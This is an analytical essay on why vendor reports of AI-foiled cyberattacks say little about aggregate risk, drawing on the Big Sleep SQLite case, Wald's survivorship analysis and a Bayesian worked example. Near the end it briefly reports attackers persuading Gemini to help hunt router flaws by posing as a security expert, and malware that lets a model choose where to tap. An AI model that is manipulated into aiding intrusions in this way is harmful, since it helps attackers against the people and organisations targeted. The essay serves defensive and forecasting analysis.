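# Why Vendor-Announced AI Defense Successes Are Weak Evidence About Aggregate Risk

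## Prevented attacks, base rates and the question forecasters ask

Vendors of AI or security products regularly announce that their AI has stopped a cyberattack. People who forecast cybercrime, such as insurers and government planners, want to estimate aggregate risk, which is how many attacks will succeed across a whole population over a given period, such as all US businesses next year, and what they will cost. An accurate announcement can still be weak evidence about aggregate risk, mostly because it doesn't show how many other attacks succeed.

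In *A summer of security*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2025), announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for security flaws, had found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers knew about and that they were close to using. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an effort to exploit a flaw against real targets. A forecaster who had estimated next year's losses the day before should probably lower that estimate very little. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, can be used to calculate the change, but only if the forecaster knows what kind of event the announcement describes and how many such events there are.

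### Flaws, attempts and breaches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is the maker's correction. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has a fix. Google says the SQLite flaw was a zero-day.

A patch protects only the machines where it is installed, and installation is slow. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly compilation of security cases from almost a hundred organisations, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalog of those attackers are already exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. These flaws are the most urgent to fix, yet the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Most of the exposure can therefore remain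 for weeks even when an AI agent finds a flaw before attackers do.

Breach statistics do not count prevented attacks, in which a defender stops an attempt or a planned attempt before it does harm. An attempt is one try at one target, but how to count tries is partly a matter of choice, since a campaign that sends ten thousand fraudulent emails could be one attempt or ten thousand. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which data has demonstrably reached an unauthorized party. Flooding a website with traffic until it goes down is normally an incident but not a breach. An attempt that a defender blocks outright is neither, because it compromises nothing.

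A base rate is how often something happens in a defined population over a defined period. To calculate one, a forecaster needs to know the number of cases in which the event could have happened. The 2026 Verizon compilation covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. To turn this count into a rate, a forecaster would have to divide it by the number of organisations whose breaches could have ended up in the compilation, and nobody has a good figure for that. Vendors' announcements are even further from a rate, because each usually covers only one case.

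The counterfactual is what would have happened without a given defense. If Big Sleep had missed the SQLite flaw, attackers might have used it against thousands of victims or only a few. Their exploit might have failed, or another researcher might have found the flaw the following week. With the flaw closed, the same attackers may also have turned to a different one. The harm Google prevented is the difference between the harm that would have occurred without the discovery and the harm that did occur, and only the second can be observed.

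### The loss identity

For any period, the total loss from cyberattacks breaks down as follows:

total loss = attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Looking backward, this is arithmetic and cannot be wrong. Attempts times the success share gives the number of successes, and that number times the average loss gives the total. Official definitions of risk have the same shape. NIST, the US standards agency, treats risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry standard for risk analysts, has a finer vocabulary: a "threat event" is an attempt, a "loss event" is a success, and "vulnerability" is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. (This last usage is a trap, because nearly everywhere else in security the word means a flaw.)

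The Open Group measures risk from the viewpoint of the party that bears the loss, usually one organisation. Aggregate risk is the sum across all such parties. If a bank's strong defences lead attackers to target a credit union instead, the bank's risk falls but the total may not change. Security researchers call this displacement.

The share of attacks that succeed can be badly misleading on its own, because losses can rise while it falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. That is 200 successful attacks and $10 million in losses. The next year, defenders adopt AI and halve the success share to 1%, while attackers adopt AI and triple their attempts to 30,000. Now 300 attacks succeed and losses reach $15 million. Defenders block 29,700 attempts, up from 9,800, so vendors could truthfully announce about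 three times as many prevented attacks in a year when losses rose by half.

AI can change all three terms, for attackers or defenders. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the effect on the attackers' side. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, then multiplies these by the probability of success and the damage. Its nine scenarios range from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access) to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it estimates the four factors without AI and with AI at the level of October 2025. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and the most important factor in one could be negligible in another. Attempts per attacker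 was never the largest driver, which the estimators attributed to the risk of drawing police attention and to limits on attackers' infrastructure.

The sizes of these effects deserve little trust, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the increase in total risk was far larger with the human estimates, in places by more than a factor of ten. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to lower losses, the decrease is partly an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. The results still support the structural point that someone who watches only one factor can miss most of the change.

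Case data point the same way, though they predate the newest models. Verizon found that from October 2024 to November 2025, the median attacker known to use AI had sought its help with 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known prior example. AI therefore seems to have helped attackers more with volume and speed than with new kinds of attack, at least up to late 2025. Verizon also noted signs that AI-assisted discovery and weaponization of flaws had grown in 2026, after its data ended.

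Defenders can reduce the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss per success. The Open Group distinguishes controls that make losses rarer from controls that make them smaller. An AI system that finds a flaw before attackers do lowers the success share. One that spots an intruder on the first day instead of the thirtieth lowers the loss per success. Attempts may also fall if attackers conclude that trying is a waste of money. Google's announcement concerns only the success share. It adds one planned attack to the failures, or a batch of them if the exploit would have worked against many targets. It doesn't show how many other attempts there were or how much loss the successful ones caused.

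Multiplying three separate forecasts gives the right expected total only if the terms vary independently, a condition the backward-looking arithmetic does not need. The Open Group assumes independence, but attackers' choice of targets can link the terms. If AI lets attackers go after richer companies, the loss per success rises while the success share falls, because richer companies also tend to defend themselves better.

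### From event to record

Nobody observes the three terms directly. An attack appears in statistics only after several steps. Someone attempts it, and it either succeeds or a defense blocks it. Someone then has to notice it and report it to the police, an insurer, a regulator or a security firm, and the recipient has to keep a dataset and share it. Events drop out at every step, and different kinds of evidence are drawn from the events that remain at different steps.

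| Evidence | Where it enters the path | What has dropped out by then |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor announcements | After a block, when the vendor chooses to publish | Successful attacks; attempts the vendor never saw; blocks it did not publicise |
| Surveys | After someone notices | Attacks that victims never detected |
| FBI complaint data | After a victim files a report | Undetected attacks; victims who told nobody, or told someone else |
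| Insurance claims | After a policyholder files a claim | Uninsured victims; losses too small to claim |
| Mandatory disclosures | After an organisation notifies a regulator or the public | Undetected breaches; events the law does not cover |
| Breach compilations | When a contributor hands over a case | Everything no contributor handled or shared |

The table leaves out counts of software flaws because they come before the path begins. A flaw is an opportunity for an attempt, and attackers never use most flaws. The table also leaves out controlled trials, in which the researcher sets the tasks and so knows the denominator from the start, but the events are staged.

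In any source that records successful attacks, the number recorded equals actual successes times the share that someone notices, times the share of those that someone reports, times the share of those that reach the dataset. If victims start reporting 15% of attacks instead of 10%, the number recorded grows by half even if the number of actual attacks stays the same. The 2026 edition of Verizon's compilation covers more breaches than any earlier one, but that total alone doesn't show whether breaches increased or collection improved. Verizon also remarks on the "culture of secrecy" around such cases, which often keeps details from its analysts even when the case reaches them.

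### The missing aircraft

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when observed cases differ systematically from the full set of cases. Survivorship bias is the form in which only cases that passed some filter are visible. The usual illustration is Abraham Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of memoranda he wrote around 1943 for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

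In the popular version of the Abraham Wald story, the US military wants to add armor where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells the officers to armor the places without holes, since planes hit there did not come back, and they take his advice. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman found very little evidence for the most dramatic parts. Most of the memoranda concern the probability that a plane survives a given number of hits, and they record no confrontation with officers. According to *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, the speaker Cameron Moll drew the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots much later, around 2005, using fictitious dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft.

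The core of the story is sound, however. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces a 1980 note in which W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group, confirms that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Casselman added a postscript conceding the point. Casselman also holds that Wald offered the military no advice, which is nearly right, though the last memorandum says its results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". CNA, the research organisation that issued the reprint, notes that analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

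How the method works matters more here than who said what to whom. One of Wald's examples, with hypothetical data, has 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Assume that every lost plane went down from enemy fire and that each hit leaves a plane the same chance q of flying on. The 29 planes that came home with two hits are then the surviving fraction q² of a larger group, which must have numbered 29/q². The same reasoning applies to the others, and the groups together must add up to the 160 planes that did not come back untouched:

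68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a single hit downs a plane roughly 15% of the time. To estimate this for each part of the plane, Wald compared the part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the exposed area, which is the share of all hits it should get if bullets land evenly.

| Part | Share of exposed area | Hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
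|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit to the fuselage is about an eighth as dangerous. Engines should have taken 27% of the 202 hits but show only 19%, and the shortfall comes from planes that are missing from the data.

Wald shows that none of this can come from the returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two parts and every hit on the returning planes is on part A. The enemy may never hit part B, or every hit on part B may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in both cases, however many there were. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information about how many planes set out and where bullets tend to land. The pattern of hits can be worked out from the geometry of the plane or by firing dummy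 bullets at it and recording where they land.

Like the returning planes, a vendor's published successes are a selected sample, in this case of attacks that failed. If a company reports only attacks that its AI stopped, the AI may stop nearly everything, or other attacks may have got through and gone unnoticed or unpublished. More announcements of the same kind do not show which is true. An air force knows how many planes it sent out, but no one keeps a count of all attempted cyberattacks.

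Wald also cautioned that the chance of surviving a hit may vary from one combat to the next, with the angle of attack or the type of gun, so predicting losses on future missions requires studying how survival depends on the factors that change. In the memoranda's final example, also hypothetical, a hit on the engine downs the plane 53% of the time if it comes from a 20-millimeter cannon and 14% of the time if it comes from a machine gun. If the enemy switches guns between missions, last month's survival rate is a poor guide to next month's. A similar problem arises when attackers adopt a better AI model.

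## What companies announce, and what stays unpublished

In its SQLite announcement, Google claimed that attackers knew of a flaw and were about to use it, that an AI agent found it, and that Google closed it in time. Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite's maintainers fixed it, but they have only Google's word for nearly everything else. In May 2026 Google's threat analysts published a second case, an exploit they believe criminals built with AI, and outsiders can confirm even less of that one.

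### The SQLite flaw

Phones, browsers and many other programs include SQLite. When a query computes totals or averages, SQLite gives each column involved an index number. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, a post to a security mailing list, reproduced Google's technical advisory on what happens with more than 32,767 columns. SQLite stores the index in a space too small for it, so 32,768 becomes −32,768. It then uses the negative number to look up an entry in an array, and reads and writes memory outside that array. An attacker who can control this may be able to run code on the machine.

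Google says it reported the flaw on 28 June 2025 and that the maintainers fixed it by 30 June. The maintainers date the corrected release to 28 June. By either account, the fix took at most two days, and anyone can inspect it.

The flaw's severity is less clear than the announcement suggested. Walker called it critical, but Google scored it 7.2 out of 10 in MITRE's public catalog of software flaws, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025). That score is rated high; critical starts at 9.0. Google also rated its urgency "green", the scale's label for reduced urgency. SQLite's maintainers described a milder problem, in which an attacker who can already inject database commands into an application might cause a read past the end of an array. Google's advisory also lists memory writes and possible remote takeover of the machine.

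AI also gets less credit in the more technical documents. Walker wrote that Big Sleep discovered the flaw, but in the catalog entry Google names a human finder, Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". A spokesperson gave the most useful account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but "could not immediately identify the vulnerability", so they passed what they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify it. On this account, people predicted the attack and the AI agent located the flaw, which could still be hard and valuable work. Nobody outside Google can tell how much longer the analysts would have needed without Big Sleep.

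The claim that an attack was imminent rests entirely on those traces. Google declined to tell The Record what they were or who the attackers were, and refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, it was unclear what information Big Sleep had received and how Google knew the flaw was at risk. There also seemed to be no earlier reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in real attacks. That is weak evidence against Google, since zero-day attacks often go unreported, but it means the claim had no similar known cases to support it. In April 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked the flaw in the catalog as having a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration exploit, which is one level below active exploitation. One would expect that marking whether Google had stopped an attack or no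 attack had been coming.

In June 2026, CISA added a flaw in Android's copy of SQLite, CVE-2025-48595, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It may be the Big Sleep flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) records that CISA listed it on 2 June, a day after Android's makers warned that it "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". OSV's *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists the function at fault in the Big Sleep case among those the fix alters. The code change, Android's *Copy 25Q2 sqlite 3.44.5 into 3.44.3 directories*, adds an error message for queries with too many "aggregate terms", the condition that Google describes in the catalog entry for the Big Sleep flaw. On 4 June, an unnamed user guessed in a note carried by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, that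 the two catalog numbers are duplicates or variants.

The match between the exploited Android flaw and the one Big Sleep found is an inference. Android's fix replaced SQLite with a newer version that included several other repairs, at least two of which also address integer overflows, so the exploited flaw could be one that those repairs fixed. Even if it is the Big Sleep flaw, the timing is uncertain. Attackers may have used it before Google found it, in which case Google did not stop them before exploitation began. They may have learned of it from the published fix and attacked phones that lacked the update. Or Google may have marked the Android flaw as exploited only because of what its analysts had seen in 2025, which is the explanation given in the CIRCL note.

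The fix was slow to reach phones. Final (2026), writing for GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, says that on 24 July 2025 SQLite released the fix for the older version Android uses. Google passed it to phone makers about two months later, but the general Android bulletin didn't include it until June 2026. Final complains that Google lets phone makers take two to six months over such updates, while capable attackers can study the patches as soon as the makers have them. Google's claim that it cut off the attackers was probably true for people using SQLite's current release, once they updated. But many Android users kept running the faulty code for most of a year, and some industrial products were even slower to get the fix. Siemens's part of the catalog entry, last updated in October 2026, lists older versions of its industrial software as affected.

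### The exploit built with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes attackers using AI. It reports that prominent cybercriminals had teamed up to plan a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular open-source, browser-based tool for administering computer systems. The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the check after the password (such as a code sent to a phone), because a developer had written an unjustified assumption of trust into the program. Ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss this kind of error. Language models are better at spotting it because they can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended.

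Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and to turn it into a weapon. Its evidence is the style of the attackers' script, which had long teaching-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a hallucinated severity score. This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weak evidence about who found the flaw, since someone who already knew of it could have asked a model for the code. Google seems to have been less sure on that point in conversation. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that Google had yet to determine whether AI had also discovered the flaw.

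The analysts wrote that their "proactive counter discovery may have prevented its use". The "may" was warranted because the attackers needed valid passwords to use the bypass, and Google did not claim to know how many they had. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the attackers' implementation had probably interfered with successful use. If so, the campaign might have failed without Google's intervention, or the attackers might have quickly corrected the errors. The amount of harm prevented would be very different in each case.

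The headlines were firmer. CyberScoop's said Google spotted the exploit "before attackers could use it", and its article called the episode an "averted disaster". SiliconANGLE called the exploit "working" in its headline and mentioned the errors in the second paragraph. Headlines about the SQLite case had less room to strengthen Google's wording, which was already strong. The Hacker News (2025) said in its headline that Big Sleep stopped exploitation. TechRepublic's *Google’s Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* credited the AI with both finding the flaw and predicting that attackers would use it, but according to the spokesperson, analysts had made that prediction before Big Sleep was involved.

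The May case does not belong in a tally of AI defense successes, though someone counting from headlines could easily include it. Google did not claim that an AI system found the criminals' exploit, and it withheld how its researchers had come across it. Separately from the case, the report mentions Big Sleep and CodeMender, an AI tool that repairs code, as proof that AI helps defenders too.

| | SQLite flaw, July 2025 | Exploit built with AI, May 2026 |
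|---|---|---|
| The flaw existed | Public code and advisory | Google's word; product unnamed |
| The maker fixed it | Public release | Google's word |
| Attackers had it | Google's word | Google's word |
| An attack was close | Google's word; traces withheld | Google's word; errors may have spoiled it |
| AI's part | Helped an analyst locate the flaw | Helped criminals write the exploit |
| Harm if Google had done nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
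| Searches that found nothing | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The last row matters as much as the others because Google could have published the same announcement after very different results. Suppose its analysts gave Big Sleep traces of a zero-day that attackers were preparing to use, and it found the flaw on its only attempt. That would be impressive. But Google could have made the same announcement if Big Sleep had received forty such sets of traces and found only one flaw. Google lists Big Sleep's publicly disclosed finds on a public tracker, but the list doesn't include searches that found nothing.

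Google does publish something close to a count of misses, though it covers all defenders together. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), an annual review by the same threat intelligence group, counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. If the SQLite attack had gone ahead and Google had noticed it, the 2025 figure would have been 91, a difference much smaller than the changes from year to year. These figures can't show what share of zero-days AI stops, because Google may have foiled others without saying so, and the 90 include only those that somebody detected. The review is still far more useful to a forecaster than the announcement, because it covers successful attacks over a whole year and its stated selection method stays roughly the same.

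### Totals of blocked attacks and saved dollars

Press coverage can change the meaning of even a sound count. Google reported tracking 90 flaws in 2025, but TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* says that Google "tracked, and helped patch" them, and that it fixed the 100 flaws from 2023. This turns a count of attackers' successes into a count of Google's defensive successes, so a worse year for victims looks like a better one for Google.

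Vendors also publish their own totals, which run into the billions. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* bulletin of April 2025 reported that the company had thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts over the previous year and was blocking about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour. These totals cover all of Microsoft's defenses, with no separate figure for AI. The sign-up rate is roughly 14 billion a year, more than one for every person alive. It counts requests, not fraudsters or accounts they seriously expected to use, and a single program can send millions of requests at almost no cost. If the program's owner responds to blocking by sending twice as many, the total doubles while the number of fraudulent accounts stays the same.

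Dollar totals have a similar problem with retries. If a thief tries to spend $500 on a stolen card and a payment system refuses seven attempts before approving the eighth, the refused payments add up to $3,500 of fraud stopped, but the loss is still $500, the same as without the system. If the system refuses all eight attempts, the total is $4,000, but it has saved at most $500. Some refused payments will also be from honest customers. A vendor could correct for all of this by counting thieves or cards instead of payments, so the total depends heavily on a choice of unit that readers seldom see.

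A count of blocked attacks also leaves out what other defenses would have stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI filter blocks 1,000 malicious emails at a company. If an older filter next in line would have caught 950 of them, the AI filter kept 50 out of employees' inboxes. If employees fall for one such message in 50, it prevented one break-in. The vendor can truthfully report 1,000 blocked attacks, but the relevant number for estimating aggregate risk is one. That number could also be zero, or twenty if the older filter is poor. To find out, someone has to switch the AI filter off for a while or look at similar companies that never had it.

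Some totals measure workload rather than attacks. Walker mentions FACADE, an AI system that has looked for insider threats at Google since 2018 and processes billions of security events a day. These events are logged actions, and nearly all of them record employees doing their jobs. Walker fairly uses the figure to convey the system's workload, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of danger.

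A total can also grow because the vendor has signed up more customers, or because its newer software records events that the older version didn't. A vendor could turn such totals into rates, because it knows how many customers it covers and at least some of the attacks that got through.

### Which attacks get a public report

The largest study of what security companies choose to publish covers spying and sabotage, mostly by governments, rather than AI. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial security firms wrote 629 of them. The other 71 came from independent research centres such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, which investigates attacks on activists and journalists.

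Researchers suspected that commercial firms under-report attacks on civil society (charities, activists, journalists and similar groups) because such groups cannot afford expensive protection. A firm's free public reports are partly advertising for its paid reports and defense services. Buyers find it very hard to measure whether a security product works, but a detailed public analysis of a dramatic break-in shows them that the firm employs clever people. The researchers used public statements, earlier research and an interview with an analyst at a prominent firm to draw up a list of three features that get an attack into a public report: an unusual technique, a well-known victim and a well-known attacker.

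Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22 (4%), a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in 30. Only eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which private companies sell to governments, against particular targets. Yet Citizen Lab's scans found infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

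Low numbers alone prove little, since attacks on civil society might be rare. The comparison with independent reports is meant to address this. When commercial reports on civil society named a government behind an attack, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, none of which appeared in the commercial set. The commercial reports recorded victims in only one African country, Egypt, and none in South America, whereas the independent reports had a dozen instances across five African countries.

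The case studies come closer to showing that companies choose what to report. APT28 is a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab examined one of its phishing campaigns and found that 21% of the targets belonged to civil society and 24% to governments. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two focused on it. Another group, Tropic Trooper, had targeted Tibetan activists. The security firm Trend Micro listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces in its report on the group, but in its analysis it described only attacks on government, healthcare, transport and technology.

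A third group spent about $1,000 on a crude campaign against Tibetans. Citizen Lab reported on the campaign, but no commercial firm did. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, the firm Recorded Future published one on the same attacker, which had by then become more sophisticated. This fits the idea that attacks get published because they are novel.

The comparison shows that commercial firms leave out a class of real attacks, but it cannot show how large that class is. The independent centres have a selection bias of their own, which the authors acknowledge, because they look for attacks on civil society. Cybersecurity Dive later quoted Maschmeyer as saying "We do not know how much is missing", because no more objective dataset exists to compare with. The authors also accept that their method cannot establish the cause of the gap. Firms may see fewer attacks on charities because charities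 are not their customers, in which case the gap would arise before any marketing decision. Either cause would have much the same effect on someone using the reports as data.

Selective publication can greatly distort how attacks appear to be divided among sectors. Suppose that attackers hit 100 companies and 100 charities in a year, and that vendors publish reports on one in five of the companies but one in fifty of the charities. The public record then shows 20 attacks on companies and two on charities, so companies appear to suffer 91% of attacks when they suffer half. An analyst could easily correct for this with the two publication rates, but nobody outside the vendors knows them.

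Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied reports on attacks, most of which had succeeded, and their data stop in 2018, well before AI agents were doing security work. Applying their result to announcements of AI successes is therefore an inference, but it looks safe in one respect, because Google announced both of its cases as firsts (in May 2026, the first zero-day exploit it had identified that it believed was built with AI). If companies publish cases because they are new, later foiled attacks will get less attention than the first, however common they become. The number of announcements would then depend on how surprising AI defense is to readers, and could fall in the years when AI defense was doing the most good.

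### The second filter

Most people, including many policymakers, learn of these reports through the news. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, by Maschmeyer and Smeets, summarises a study of which operations in commercial threat reports journalists went on to cover. The article opens with two reports by the Russian firm Kaspersky. In 2014 Kaspersky exposed The Mask, a spying group that it considered the most advanced in the world and that had been active since at least 2007, and the press hardly noticed. When Kaspersky reported on Olympic Destroyer, the attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics, more than 2,000 news stories followed.

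The study used regression to estimate how each feature of an operation related to its coverage, holding the others constant. Operations that used a zero-day received significantly more stories. Operations against military or financial targets received fewer, which the researchers had not expected. Disruptive attacks got more coverage than spying, as the Olympics example would suggest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the attacker was Russia, China, Iran or North Korea also made no significant difference.

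That last result suggests that journalists do not add to the tilt found in the earlier study, where commercial reports on civil society mostly blamed the West's main adversaries. Journalists do seem to favour zero-days, on top of the security firms' own preference for unusual techniques. The authors call this combination a "double bias". Their sample contains only operations that a commercial firm had already chosen to publish, so the study can measure only what the press does with that selection. It also shows correlations rather than editors' reasons.

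Both Google cases involved zero-days, the feature that most reliably attracts coverage. In Verizon's case data, however, attackers used AI mainly for well-documented techniques. People who follow security news will therefore hear much more about AI and zero-days than about AI and ordinary phishing, whatever share of the damage each causes.

Journalists can also scrutinize vendors' claims. SecurityWeek's article on Big Sleep attributed the claim to Google in its headline and listed what the company would not explain. Most of what the public knows about how the flaw was found comes from a spokesperson's answer to a reporter's question. News coverage filters information through both the choice of stories and their wording, and some outlets are careful about the wording.

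### What vendors know, and whether alarm sells

Vendor reports are still worth reading. Google draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business, on what it sees people doing with its Gemini models, and on its own research. No university has comparable data, and no government publishes any. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay describe the growth of commercial reporting as clearly positive, and call the reports something close to a public good, free to everyone and useful to defenders. They fault the firms for omissions but don't accuse them of fabrication.

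Companies often have honest reasons for secrecy too. If Google had described the traces it found in 2025, the attackers would have learned what gave them away and removed those traces next time. Naming the administration tool in May 2026 could have led other criminals to look for installations whose owners had not yet updated them. This second reason weakens as updates spread, which is consistent with Google publishing the full mechanics of the SQLite flaw on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the fix. Google has published no evidence of the planned attack, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a source, which might be necessary for years, or whether the evidence is thin.

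Vendors also publish accounts of attacks that succeeded. On 1 December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider, and The Hacker News summarised the account in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). About seven minutes after the first command that investigators could recover, the attacker was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker also planted remote-control programs on three further servers within 13 minutes, and changed passwords, tools and routes after each failure. The compromised machines contacted a server running CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for authorised security testing. Microsoft noted that the techniques were largely familiar and that the link to the platform "doesn't show how each action was performed", a caveat it could have left out if it wanted to cause alarm.

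Google has also disclosed findings that reflect badly on its products. Its May 2026 report describes a group with suspected ties to China that posed as a security expert to persuade Gemini to help look for flaws in router software. It also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and lets the model decide where to tap. More reassuringly, Google reported that although propagandists had used AI to draft material, it had seen none of that material in circulation and no breakthrough from it.

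Some companies go further and forecast that defenders will lose ground. In August 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security vendors, told reporters in New York that advanced AI had caused a generational shift in the balance between protecting information and breaking into it. *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) reports their warning that attackers already use AI to move faster than modern defenses can handle. The company had spent months in security programs run by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had seen more of the strongest models than most of its audience.

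A company that sells protection gains from fear of attack as well as from confidence in its products, so warnings like this are not admissions against interest, to which a forecaster could give extra credit. Well before AI agents existed, scholars complained that security firms exaggerate threats to sell more. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay note that a typical commercial report describes a threat first and then the products that deal with it. Google's May report follows this pattern, describing criminals' use of AI and then Google's own. Lenny Zeltser, the security chief of the software company Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that a good report "boosts the firm's reputation and helps bring sales leads", and an alarming report may do that as well as a triumphant one.

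The bias in vendor publications is hard to correct because announcements of foiled attacks lower estimates of risk, warnings raise them, and no one has measured which effect is stronger. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether to adjust up or down. Both kinds of publication also focus on the newest techniques and the best-known attackers, so averaging them would still leave out routine attacks on small businesses.

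A vendor would reveal more by describing an attack that its own AI product should have stopped and did not. The Microsoft report is candid, but it does not describe such a failure, because the intruder at the internet provider got in through a custom-built application on a Linux server, not through a Microsoft product.

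## How far a published success should move a forecast

A forecaster who reads that an AI system stopped an attack has to decide how much to change an estimate. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds, where 3 to 1 means a probability of 75%:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a forecaster thinks breaches are equally likely to fall or rise this year, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A report that is four times as probable in a year of falling breaches moves the odds to 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that breaches will fall. A report that is equally probable in either kind of year leaves the odds at 1 to 1, even if the report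 is accurate and the defense was excellent.

Most vendor announcements are close to the second case. In good years and bad, a large security company blocks attacks every day and wants to publicize some of these successes. The forecaster therefore needs to know how often such announcements would appear in each kind of year.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a country had 100,000 attempted attacks last year, and 10% succeeded. For simplicity, every success counts as a breach. A forecaster is weighing two scenarios for this year. In the better one, attackers make as many attempts as before and defenses improve. In the worse one, defenses improve less and attackers use AI to make 50% more attempts.

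| | Last year | Better world | Worse world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Breaches | 10,000 | 8,000 | 13,500 |
| Blocked attacks | 90,000 | 92,000 | 136,500 |

In the worse scenario, vendors stopped 91% of attempts, up from 90% last year, and blocked 52% more attacks, but breaches still rose by 35% because attempts grew by about 50%.

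Suppose that vendors publicize one blocked attack in 10,000. The forecaster should expect 9.2 announcements in the better world and 13.65 in the worse one. If each blocked attack has the same small, independent chance of publicity, the probability of at least one announcement is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. This probability is 99.99% in the better world and slightly higher in the worse one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A forecaster who learns only that a vendor's AI stopped an attack should barely change the forecast.

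The number of announcements gives slightly more information. The probability of seeing exactly 13 is 10.8% in the worse world and 5.5% in the better one, a ratio of about 2 to 1. A forecaster who started at even odds should therefore give the worse world a 66% chance and raise the expected number of breaches from 10,750 to about 11,650. The forecast should rise with 12 or more announcements and fall with 11 or fewer. In this example, many success stories are mildly bad news, because vendors have more blocked attacks to write about when attackers try more often.

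Even this 2 to 1 ratio assumes vendors are equally keen on publicity in both worlds. If firms in the better world publicize successes 1.5 times as readily, perhaps because they have better products to sell, they will make 13.8 announcements. That is almost the same as 13.65, so the likelihood ratio returns to about 1.

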